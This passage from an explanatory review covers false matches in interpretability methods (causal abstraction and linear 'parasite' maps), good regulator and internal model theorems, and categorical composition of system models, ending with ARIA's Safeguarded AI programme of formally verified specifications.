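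The theorem only proves that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. On the equality task, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy even when the network had random weights. They then tested Pythia, a family of language models with public versions saved throughout training, on sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a book. Ben gave it to", where the answer is "Anna". The algorithm checks whether the repeated name is the first or second one and outputs the other. Of the models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. But non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy for all four sizes with random weights. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to solve the task around training step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once training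 had finished.

One reply is that a good map must work beyond the data that produced it. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps on sentences with names not used in training, accuracy was low. But on the equality task their maps did work on new inputs, so ordinary held-out data is not always a strong enough test.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem does not hold. This assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but described small recurrent networks that clearly use such representations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear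 maps when there is independent reason to expect linear storage. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Researchers had the same problem with probes, small models trained to read a variable from hidden states. They tried penalising complexity and measuring how well a probe could memorise random labels, but never agreed on a solution.

### False matches with linear maps

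*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, shows that linear maps can also find variables that the network does not use. It combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with another that controls the output, although the network never connects the two.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers: g, which is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one, and n, which makes the next verb singular if it is −1 and plural if it is 1. The network ignores g when choosing the verb. The sentences "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" have the states (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and both continue with "is". In the invertible linear coordinates p = g and q = n − g, these states become (−1, 0) and (1, −2). Copying p from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (1, 0), which means g = 1 and n = q + g = 1, so the verb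 becomes plural. The experiment suggests that gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural, but this effect comes from the change of coordinates.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such linear maps exist whenever the two directions separate the states clearly enough. They prove a similar result for rotations, which preserve lengths, under stricter conditions. In experiments, they used rotations followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In a version of Pythia with about a billion parameters, these maps made the gender of the subject control the verb's number. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

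The second experiment tests an algorithm that researchers had actually proposed. In a benchmark for interpretability methods, they suggested that a language model might represent the carry in addition as a variable, such as the one carried when adding 27 and 64. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, but earlier work had failed to find the carry with rotations. The slightly more flexible maps did find a variable that changes the answer by ten when swapped, as a carry should. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace that contained it. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model therefore seems to have little need for this subspace in addition, although other components may have compensated for the loss.

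They also moved hidden states to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. For the false variables, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, a single direction could both separate the inputs and change the output. The hidden states for each group of sentences also already lay in the region that produces that group's output.

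However, right angles are not conclusive evidence. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described similar illusions in which one of the directions has no effect on the output, and called them unfaithful for that reason. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation in one layer may partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues therefore define a false variable by the causal independence of the two directions, and acknowledge that they have no general test for it. For gender and verb number, knowledge of English is enough to decide this. For a proposed variable such as the carry, high interchange accuracy needs other supporting evidence, such as how removing the variable affects the network's normal performance.

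## Whether a good regulator must contain a model

When researchers search a network for an algorithm, the search itself can create the match they find. Another approach is to infer a model from success at a task. If every system that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them, then good control is evidence of a model. Cyberneticians, control theorists and AI researchers have all proved theorems of this kind, but they use different definitions of "model", some of them very weak.

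### Conant and Ashby's theorem

The slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their set-up, a system is in state s with a fixed probability p(s). A regulator responds with an action r, which it chooses with probability p(r | s), and r and s together determine an outcome z. The regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome,

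H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which is 0 when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcome becomes harder to predict. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator produces actions that are related to the system's states by a mapping h from states to actions.

Suppose that half of all days are cold and half are warm, and that a room reaches these temperatures:

| Day | Heater off | Left element on | Right element on | Cooling unit on |
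|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10° | 20° | 20° | 5° |
| Warm | 20° | 30° | 30° | 5° |

The proof first shows that an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes from the same state. Suppose a regulator leaves the heater off on warm days and turns it on with probability 3/4 on cold days. The room is then at 20° on seven days out of eight and at 10° on the eighth, which gives an entropy of 0.54 bits. Heating more often on cold days makes the distribution more uneven and so lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator can still mix the left and right elements, since both give 20°. The second step picks one of them, and the resulting assignment of one action to each kind of day is the mapping h.

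So the proof shows that some optimal regulator is a function of the system's state. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the two elements does equally well. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases but call them unnecessarily complex. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, doubts that they are, because a regulator without noise may be harder to build than one with some.

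The bigger weakness is that h can be any function. Running the cooling unit every day also gives an entropy of 0, and then h is constant, much like the functor that sends every system to a single unchanging state. In Thobani's example, a golf green slopes so that every putt goes in, so a putter fixed at 63 degrees counts as a model of the hole's location. At the opposite extreme, Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a LessWrong post, that the proof gives the regulator the system's state as its input, so a regulator that merely copies its input also counts as a model.

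A room that is always at 5° is also a poor result. A commenter on the post made this objection with the example of a city whose streets reliably fill with rubbish because the regulator does nothing. Another replied, correctly, that Conant and Ashby had openly defined success as low entropy. But under that definition, "good" in the slogan means only "predictable".

### Wentworth's repair

In Wentworth's version of the problem, the regulator first receives data X about the system's state S and stores a memory M. It then receives a second input Y, which determines the decision it faces, and acts on M and Y alone. It now aims to maximise expected utility, and M must hold as little information as possible.

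Suppose the data are one of four weather reports, a, b, c and d, which give probabilities of rain of 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. Later someone offers a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price Y. The best policy is to accept when the probability of rain exceeds the price. If the price is always 0.5, the memory only has to separate a from the other three reports. If the price may be 0.5 or 0.75, it must also separate d from b and c. It then has exactly one value for each probability of rain.

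Wentworth proves that the values of the smallest memory M correspond one to one with the possible distributions over S given X, provided that any two different distributions call for different actions for at least one Y. Two values of X that give the same distribution call for the same actions, so M stores them as the same value. Two that give different distributions call for different actions for some Y, so M must distinguish them.

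The conditions are demanding, since the regulator must be optimal and must use as little memory as possible. With more memory, it could store the whole report. The result also leaves open how M encodes the distribution. In a comment on the post, Wentworth treats the question of when a regulator's model mirrors the system's inner structure as a separate problem.

### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is a related result in control theory for systems that change over time. It is usually summarized as the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a dynamic model of its environment. According to *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation on LessWrong, every word of that summary needs qualification.

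Consider a room that should stay at 20°. It loses d degrees every hour, and a unit that can heat or cool adds u degrees. The controller measures only the error e, which is 20 minus the temperature. If it sets u = e/2 and the loss is 3, the temperature settles at 14°, because the unit supplies 3 degrees only when the error is 6. A memory m removes the error. Let u = 2e + m, and let m become m + e each hour:

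| Hour | Temperature | Error e | Memory m | Heating u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The memory has settled at the heat loss. If the loss rises to 5, the memory settles at 5 within two hours.

Now suppose the loss alternates between 2 and 4. As long as the temperature stays at 20°, the error is 0, so the controller gets no information about whether the current loss is 2 or 4. The memory above would then stay constant and supply the same heat every hour, and the room would drift from 20°. A controller that sets u = m and changes m to 6 − m + e does hold the temperature. Once the error is 0, its memory alternates between 2 and 4 in step with the loss, without any input.

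### The principle as a map of systems

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, restate the principle in categorical systems theory, which describes systems and their interactions with categories. A system has a set of states X, a set of inputs I and an update function upd_X from X × I to X. A map from a system X to a system M has a function f from states to states, and a function g that turns a state and input of X into an input of M, such that

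f(upd_X(x, i)) = upd_M(f(x), g(x, i)).

M models X if f reaches every state of M and, for each x, g reaches every input of M. If neither system has inputs, X and M are discrete dynamical systems, and f is a natural transformation from X to M that reaches every state of M. The map from the 12-hour clock to the three-colour lamp is an example.

Baltieri and colleagues extract four assumptions from the control literature:

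1. The environment runs by itself. The plant, here the room, responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually enters a set of target states that it never leaves.
3. Within this set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. Within this set, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

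The first three imply that the controller models the whole system, including itself. With the fourth, it also models the environment alone. In the room with the alternating loss, the target states are those with temperature 20° and m = d. The map from environment to controller sends d to m = d, and it commutes with the dynamics because d and m then both change to 6 − d.

The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. That assumption also excludes many working controllers, such as one that keeps a noisy room within a margin around 20° and must go on reacting to the temperature. Baltieri and colleagues find the fourth assumption hard to motivate. Adding a blinking light to the controller would violate it without making the room any warmer or colder.

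Thobani examines Wonham's version, which rules out constant controllers by also requiring different environment states to correspond to different controller states. A rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate still satisfies this version. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and radioactive decay inside the rock serves as a clock. From the rock's position and the clock, one can work out whether each later wave is high or low, so the rock's states can be grouped into "high" and "low" to match the waves perfectly. This resembles Newman's objection, because the grouping is derived from the waves. Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use.

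Baltieri and colleagues then connect the control theorists' models to beliefs. Someone who sees only the lamp can infer which hours are possible. If it shows colour 1, the hour is 1, 4, 7 or 10. An hour later it shows colour 2, and the possible hours have each moved on by one, to 2, 5, 8 and 11. Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model of a system without inputs gives such an interpretation, and that the interpretation satisfies the equation for Bayesian filtering, which updates beliefs about a changing hidden state as observations arrive. Their Markov category replaces probabilities with sets of possibilities, so each arrow sends an element to a non-empty set of possible results. However, the beliefs never depend on the observations, and the beliefs for different model states never overlap.

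### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl et al., 2025) drops these restrictions. The agent has a set of states, an action for each state, and a rule that determines its next state from its current state and a sensor reading. The environment takes the action, changes state and returns the reading. An observer chooses a set G of pairs (agent state, environment state) that count as good. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R of pairs that the coupled system never leaves.

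Take an ordinary thermostat with the states "on" and "off". The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reports "low" at 19° or below, "high" at 21° or above and "middle" otherwise. The thermostat switches on at "low", switches off at "high" and otherwise stays as it is. If G requires a temperature between 19° and 21°, then R is the cycle

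(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19).

The observer reads R as a table of beliefs. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the temperature is 19° or 20°, and when it is off, 20° or 21°. These beliefs change as a reasoner's would. If the thermostat is on, the next temperature must be 20° or 21°. If the sensor then reports "high", the temperature must be 21°, so the thermostat switches off and its belief becomes "20 or 21". If the sensor reports "middle", the temperature must be 20°, but the thermostat stays on and its belief returns to "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to lose information in this way, but never to exclude a temperature that is still possible.

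Their theorem states that the agent is a good regulator with sets G and R exactly when the beliefs read off from R update consistently, always imply that the goal is met, and are non-empty for at least one agent state. The only other assumptions are that the agent and environment are deterministic and change in discrete steps. The proof is only a few lines long because "the system never leaves R" and "the beliefs update consistently" are the same condition.

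The observer chooses what counts as the agent, what its goal is and which R to use, and different choices can attribute different beliefs to the same machine. Apart from a technical detail, the observer could equally treat the room as regulating the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say that the observer *interprets* the agent as having a model. The dynamics still limit which interpretations are consistent.

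Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model, and these seemed to refute Conant and Ashby. Virgo and colleagues respond with the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so its belief is always the whole of R. The theorem ascribes a model to it, but a trivial one. By contrast, a detective eliminating suspects would have beliefs that change with the evidence. The thermostat lies between them, since its state narrows three acceptable temperatures to two. The theorem therefore survives the counterexamples only because it allows trivial models, so good regulation alone does not show that a model is of any interest. Virgo and colleagues leave open how to measure triviality.

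### Capable agents and what their choices reveal

A doorstop performs one task in one environment. Two results from Google DeepMind require success across many tasks and so reach a stronger conclusion, as Wentworth's repair does.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision, which does not affect its environment. The environment is a causal model, and the best decision depends on the model's probabilities. An intervention, or a random mixture of interventions, changes the model's variables, and the agent receives a description of the change. For almost all such problems, the optimal decisions under all these interventions and mixtures determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the agent's utility.

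For example, suppose an inspector accepts or rejects parts without seeing them and scores 1 for each correct decision. Each part is faulty with an unknown probability p. An experimenter makes each part faulty with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, so a part is faulty with probability q + (1 − q)p. An optimal inspector starts to reject parts when this probability exceeds 1/2. If the switch happens at q = 0.375, the experimenter can infer that p = 0.2. If the switching point changes when the experimenter fixes the oven's temperature at different values, the temperature affects the faults. If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its shortfall, and the method may miss weak causal links.

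In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the goals and let the agent's actions change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the state and acts without randomness. For every goal of up to n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

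To find the probability P that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, one offers the agent a choice. If it starts by going left, it must then try the action N times and reach the next state at most k times. If it starts by going right, it must reach it more than k times. Let P = 0.3 and N = 10. Reaching the state at most twice has probability 0.38, and at most three times 0.65, so an optimal agent goes right for k = 2 and left for k = 3. The switch gives the estimate 3/10. In general, the error is at most

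√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with fifty tries has 101 sub-goals, so with P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1 the error is at most 0.07. The bound shrinks as n grows even if the agent often fails, but very rare transitions may go unlearned. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such extraction works for agents that are good only at goals for the next step.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall stayed small. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random, if δ is below 1/2, and to agents that see only part of the environment's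 state. A further version needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences.

These theorems recover the environment's actual probabilities, whereas Virgo and colleagues show only that an observer can consistently ascribe beliefs about it. But the recovered model summarizes the agent's choices, and a giant table listing a good action for every goal and history would pass the test. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show whether the agent uses a model to plan, so their result doesn't meet Thobani's requirement either. The two theorems also recover different information. If two variables change together at each step, the transition probabilities generally do not determine which causes the other, so an agent can handle every goal without knowing this, but it needs to know it to handle every intervention.

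### Where category theory does the work

Conant and Ashby, Wentworth, Richens and their colleagues, and Cifuentes use ordinary probability. Virgo and colleagues draw the coupled system as a string diagram, but their proof needs only sets and functions.

Category theory contributes most to the work of Baltieri and colleagues. It supplies their definition of a map between systems, in which the model's input may depend on both the system's state and the system's input. This lets them compare a closed system with a component that receives inputs. Category theory also puts the control theorists' models and Bayesian beliefs in the same category, where one can derive the beliefs from the models. The proof of that step uses a general property of Markov categories, but one could also check it element by element, since the arrows are functions to sets of possibilities.

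Virgo and colleagues suggest a more ambitious use of category theory, which they have not yet carried out. It might remove the observer's choices by describing together every division of a system into agent and environment, every goal and every way of achieving it.

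## Assembling models of the world from parts

A factory or a power grid is usually too large to model all at once, so modellers describe its pieces separately and then join the descriptions. Each description has to allow for influences from outside the piece. An open dynamical system does this through inputs that affect how its state changes, and it also has outputs that can affect other systems.

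### Joining two tanks

In *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams* (2014), Vagner, Spivak and Lerman work through a textbook problem about two tanks of salt water. Tank 1 holds 30 gallons and tank 2 holds 20.

| From | To | Gallons per minute | Ounces of salt per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Tank 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Outside | Tank 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Tank 1 | Tank 2 | 3 | as in tank 1 |
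| Tank 2 | Tank 1 | 1.5 | as in tank 2 |
| Tank 2 | Outside | 2.5 | as in tank 2 |

Each tank gains as much water as it loses, so its state is one number, the ounces of salt Q that it contains. An open system needs a rule that gives the rate of change Q′ from the state and the inputs, and a readout that gives the outputs from the state alone:

Tank 1: Q₁′ = −0.1·Q₁ + a₁ + b₁, with output p = 0.1·Q₁

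Tank 2: Q₂′ = −0.2·Q₂ + a₂ + b₂, with outputs q = 0.075·Q₂ and r = 0.125·Q₂

The inputs a and b are inflows of salt in ounces per minute. Tank 1 loses a tenth of its salt each minute because 3 of its 30 gallons leave. Neither description mentions the other tank. The wiring is a separate list of each input's source: b₁ comes from q, b₂ from p, and a₁ and a₂ from outside.

```
           ┌───────── q ──────────┐
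           v                      │
1.5 ──>[ tank 1 ]──── p ────>[ tank 2 ]──── r ──>
                                  ^
3 ────────────────────────────────┘
```

Substituting along the wires gives the joined system:

Q₁′ = −0.1·Q₁ + 0.075·Q₂ + 1.5

Q₂′ = 0.1·Q₁ − 0.2·Q₂ + 3

The plant's only output is r = 0.125·Q₂. The paper's final matrix has 1 in place of 0.125, which contradicts the readout of tank 2. The tanks settle at 42 and 36 ounces of salt, with 4.5 ounces entering and leaving the plant every minute.

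Vagner and colleagues express this substitution, which students do without noticing, as a functor. Here a box is an object, not an arrow as in the string diagrams of earlier sections, and consists only of a list of input and output ports. An arrow is a wiring that places one or more boxes inside a larger one. The functor sends each box to the set of all open systems with those ports, and each wiring to the function that turns systems for the inner boxes into a system for the outer box.

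The functor equation concerns wirings nested inside other wirings. If the plant drains into a basin, engineers get the same equations whether they join the two tanks first and then connect the plant to the basin, or wire all three together at once.

When outputs depend only on the state, boxes can be wired in a loop without contradiction. If each of two boxes instantly returned its input plus 1, and they were wired in a ring, some signal x would have to satisfy x = x + 2, which is impossible. In the plant, p depends only on the salt already in tank 1, so no such equation arises.

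### Maps that respect the wiring

Besides a way to join systems, a modeller needs maps between them to replace a detailed part with a coarse one or to work out what the joined system will do. Libkind and Myers (2025) argue in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* that the two usual frameworks, wiring diagrams and monoidal categories, leave out these maps. Some earlier extensions allowed maps only between systems with identical interfaces. Others allowed the interfaces to differ but required every interface to be divided into inputs and outputs.

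One of their examples uses a counter whose state is 0 or 1. At each step it adds its input to its state, modulo 2, and its output is its state. If the output s of one counter feeds the input of another with state t, and the first receives the input a, the pair changes by

(s, t) ↦ (s + a, t + s), modulo 2.

While a is 1, the pair runs through 00, 10, 01, 11 and back to 00. With s as the ones digit and t as the twos digit, this is 0, 1, 2, 3, 0. Libkind and Myers call the result a mod 4 counter, but it counts correctly only while the input stays at 1. If a is 0, a counter should keep its value, but when s is 1 this pair alternates between 10 and 11 because the second counter keeps adding s.

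The maps of systems in the previous section had a function f on states and a function that translates inputs, and f had to commute with the updates. These systems also have outputs, so a map here needs a function h on outputs as well, with

h(read₁(x)) = read₂(f(x)),

where "read" gives a system's output in a given state. The translation of an input may depend on the state only through the output. Many different things turn out to be maps in this sense. A trajectory is a map from a timeline, the system whose states are the whole numbers and which always steps from n to n + 1. A steady state is a map from a system with a single state, and a simplification is a map from a detailed system to a coarse one.

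The theory's main addition is that maps of the parts combine into a map of the whole if they agree on the wires. For example, with the input held at 1, the first counter has the trajectory 0, 1, 0, 1. The second, given the inputs 0, 1, 0, 1, has the trajectory 0, 0, 1, 1. The outputs of the first are the inputs of the second, so the two trajectories combine into the trajectory 00, 10, 01, 11 of the pair.

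The steady state of the plant can also be computed from its parts. A tank is steady when salt leaves as fast as it enters, so p = 1.5 + q for tank 1. Tank 2 returns 3/8 of its outflow, so q = 3/8·(3 + p). The only values that satisfy both equations are p = 4.2 and q = 2.7, which again give 42 and 36 ounces.

Maps between models of the parts can fail to agree on the wires. Suppose one engineer rewrites the model of tank 1 in grams and leaves tank 2 in ounces. The conversion is a valid map from the old model of tank 1 to the new one, but an inflow of 4.2 ounces now enters the model of tank 2 as 119 ounces. The engineers must also convert the inflow of tank 2 to grams.

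Libkind and Myers express the condition in a double category, which has two kinds of arrow, here wirings and maps between interfaces. A square with wirings on two opposite sides and interface maps on the other two means that these wirings and maps are compatible, and squares compose in both directions. The same definitions cover systems that share variables, as in mechanics, and Petri nets glued at common places. Gluing a net for infection to a net for recovery at the place "infected" gives the standard epidemic model with susceptible, infected and recovered people. Merging "recovered" with "susceptible" gives a map from this model to one in which people can catch the disease again.

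The paper gives definitions and general constructions but no new predictions about epidemics or counters. Its practical value would come from planned work on systems that carry certificates, where proofs about each part, under assumptions about its neighbours, would yield a proof about the whole.

### Tables as a category

A model also needs data. A database schema is a category whose objects are tables and whose arrows are columns that point from the rows of one table to the rows of another. A functor from this category to sets fills the tables. Take a schema for the salt plant:

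```
Reading ──(from)──> Sensor ──(in)──> Tank
```

| Reading | from |
|---|---|
| r1 | s1 |
| r2 | s2 |
| r3 | s2 |

| Sensor | in |
|---|---|
| s1 | T1 |
| s2 | T2 |

| Tank |
|---|
| T1 |
| T2 |

The functor sends each object to a set of rows and each arrow to a function. The path in∘from takes r3 to s2 and then to T2, so r3 is a reading of tank 2. Because arrows must become functions, every reading comes from exactly one sensor in the table. In 2012, David Spivak and Robert Kent proposed ologs (short for "ontology logs"), which are schemas labeled in ordinary language, such as "a sensor" and "is in". "A tank contains a sensor" is not a valid arrow, since a tank may contain several sensors or none.

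Spivak also showed how functors between schemas move data. Suppose an auditor's schema has only the tables Measurement and Vessel, with an arrow from one to the other. A functor from the auditor's schema to the plant's sends Measurement to Reading, Vessel to Tank, and the arrow to the path in∘from. Composing this functor with the plant's data functor determines every row of the auditor's tables. In those tables, r1 belongs to T1, and r2 and r3 belong to T2.

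A construction called the left Kan extension can also move data forward into a larger schema, adding only what the new arrows require. If the plant adds a table Site and an arrow from Tank to Site, the extension creates two placeholder rows, "the site of T1" and "the site of T2". If it adds a table Alarm with an arrow from Alarm to Tank, that table stays empty, because no old row points to an alarm.

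### Searching a schema or changing it

*Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science* (Wang and Buehler, 2026) applies this machinery to AI agents that do research. Each table represents a type of scientific product, such as protein structures, fitted equations or reports, and each arrow is a tool that turns one type into another. The data functor records what the agents have produced so far. Linking each row to the rows derived from it gives a provenance graph, which lets someone trace a claim back to its raw data.

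They distinguish retrieval, search and discovery. Retrieval adds a row to an existing table, search finds a new combination of existing tools and types, and discovery changes the schema by adding a type, tool or test that it lacked. To identify what a discovery adds, they carry the old data into the new schema by a left Kan extension, map the result to the data the system holds afterwards, and look for rows outside the image of this map.

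Suppose both tanks in the plant stand at a site called North, and the new table also lists an empty site called South. Both placeholders map to North, so South is part of the residue, as any alarm would be. A discovery must also pass a gate, a test that decides whether to accept the revision.

In the first of two cases Wang and Buehler describe, a system called Builder/Breaker revises a law that predicts how much each part, or residue, of a protein moves. The model treats the protein as a network of springs. Revisions must pass a gate based on description length, the number of bits needed to state a law and the errors it leaves. The accepted law relates a residue's flexibility to how much it gives under all the network's vibrations, and this relationship depends on how much the residue takes part in the slow, collective ones. Wang and Buehler count this as a new type of interaction, not just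 an extra term.

In the second case, a system called CategoryScienceClaw models the stiffness of a network of fibres. It uses the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises each parameter, to select a model that includes the fibres' directions over one that includes only their number. The system also records the rejected model and the results of perturbation tests.

Wang and Buehler say that their distinction avoids subjective judgements of novelty, but it depends on how someone drew the first schema. If the protein schema had included conditioned features from the start, finding the same law would have been search. The residue is also easy to produce, because a fictitious site typed into the new table counts as much as a real one. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) also distinguishes a new artifact from a claim that the evidence supports. Knowing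 a claim's provenance is not enough to judge how strong the claim may be.

The gates must therefore supply the evidence, but *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) finds them too weak for this. An information criterion uses the same data that the system used to fit its revision, so no independent predictor checks the result. Wang and Buehler also report no comparison that controls for the amount of computation. The residue measures only the extra bits that the revision needs, so it does not prove that the old schema was incapable of the result. The two cases do show that agents can record a change of schema in a form that others can inspect, but tests on new proteins and new fibre networks are still needed to determine whether the changes were discoveries.

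### Gluing decision problems

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of the next state after each action, and a reward for each action. Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu (2022) make these processes the objects of a category in *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning*. An arrow from one process to another maps states to states and actions to actions, preserving the transition probabilities and rewards.

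Two processes that share a part can then be glued along it. The result, called a pushout, contains both processes with their shared part merged into one, and nothing else. The journal version (2025) compares this to combining puzzle pieces. For example, a robot might fetch an object from inside a box and then place it on a shelf, with "the arm holds the object" as the shared part.

Gluing the tasks together does not automatically combine their solutions. Suppose a robot must reach one of two doors and then a charger in as few steps as possible.

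| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the charger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Right | 3 | 1 | 4 |

A robot that learns the first task alone goes left and takes 12 steps, although 4 would be enough. If there were only one door, the fastest route to the charger would include the fastest route to the door, so the robot could learn the two tasks separately.

Bakirtzis and colleagues prove that following the best policy for each task is optimal for the whole under two conditions. Once the agent completes a task, it must not be able to return to it. The values of the states must also be monotonic, which they relate to short-sighted choices being best overall. The first condition is easy to meet by deleting actions. The second depends on the world, and it fails for the two doors. In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2024), a companion paper with robot-arm experiments,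 Bakirtzis, Savvas and colleagues call monotonicity a strong assumption. All their experiments satisfy it, so they support gluing where the theorem already applies.

The category also describes a safety measure in which the designer keeps an agent away from obstacles by removing the obstacle states and every action that has a positive probability of leading to one. Removing two sets of obstacles separately and then intersecting the resulting processes gives the same process as removing both at once. The guarantee concerns the probabilities in the model, so an agent on a wet floor may still slide into an obstacle if the model gives slipping a probability of zero.

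### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded work on composing such models on a large scale, as well as Libkind and Myers's paper. Its Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which would verify its outputs before anyone used them.

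In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), programme director Nora Ammann explains the reasons for using category theory. Real systems mix continuous physics with discrete software, random environments and neural networks. Specialists already have a modelling language for each, such as differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets, but choosing only one would exclude the systems it describes badly. ARIA therefore wants a common foundation in which people can express and combine all these languages. Ammann calls category theory a "bet" on how to build one. Her reason is that graphs, circuits, Petri nets and program syntax trees are all diagrams of objects related by rules. The foundation should also handle probabilities together with unquantifiable uncertainty.

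Specifications would accompany the models. A specification might set an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to what would happen if the AI system did nothing. A certificate would then provide checkable evidence that a system meets its specification. Ammann draws a comparison with the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which is the basis of the query language SQL.

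ARIA has since changed direction because AI progressed faster than it expected in its first thesis and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. It cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models to the tools for modelling and proof. It kept the work on theory, on databases for proofs, on how people and AI agents write and review specifications, and on governance. Work on applications continues, but they may now be purely digital, and cybersecurity is the priority. The wider goal is now a more resilient society instead of an agreed gatekeeper.

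The second version of the thesis starts from the problem that AI agents produce code far faster than people can verify it, so ARIA wants AI agents to produce the proofs as well. The main precedent Ammann cites is an American military research programme in which formally verified components, including an operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. This is good evidence for formal proof but not for the categorical foundation, which ARIA's programme has yet to test at that scale.

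The thesis's reading list includes no long reference text on the systems theory. In May 2026 Ammann still described a reference definition of the modelling languages, with a library of results on composition, as a goal of the programme. Libkind and Myers presented their 2025 paper as the first in a series, and they cite Myers's earlier book on categorical systems theory as a 2021 manuscript. The reading list does include an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and Myers on composing certificates of stability under assumptions about neighbouring parts, one of the topics Libkind and Myers had announced.

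### Exact composition of a false model

A functor guarantees that the equations of the whole follow from those of the parts and the wiring, but not that any of these are true. In the salt plant model, a wire passes its value on instantly. Suppose the real pipe from tank 1 to tank 2 holds 6 gallons. At 3 gallons per minute, the water takes two minutes to get through. Once the plant settles, each gallon in the pipe contains 1.4 ounces of salt, so the pipe holds 8.4 ounces. The model omits this salt and puts the plant's total at 78 ounces instead of 86.4, even though both tank models are right and the composition is exact.

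An engineer has to know about the pipe to repair this model. Once the engineer adds it as a third box, the functor gives the equations for all three. Libkind and Myers state as a basic idea of their field that a system interacts with its environment only through its interface. For a physical system, this is a claim about the world, and a leak or shared power supply missing from the interface makes it false.

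Small errors in the parts can also become large ones in the whole. Suppose we estimate that a plant recycles 90% of the material that passes through a reactor, and 1 ton of new material arrives every hour. The flow x through the reactor satisfies x = 1 + 0.9x, so we predict that it settles at 10 tons an hour. If the true share is 95%, the flow settles at 20 tons an hour, so an error of five percentage points in one part makes the prediction for the whole half the true value. Rischel and Weichwald's additive bound on errors does not cover this case, because it applies to successive simplifications of a whole model and not to parts joined in a loop.

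Ammann accepts the main point of the objection. As machines take over the proofs, she writes, the need for trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must audit. The programme also plans to compare a running system's observations with the model and flag anomalies. For climate, epidemics and the economy, where the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness.

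Composition makes a false model easier to correct, because each part has ports that someone can measure. In the salt plant, gauges on the two tanks would confirm their equations. But after a change in the salt supply, the gauge at the far end of the pipe would lag two minutes behind the one at the near end, so the engineers would know to look at the pipe.

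## Gradient-based learning as composition

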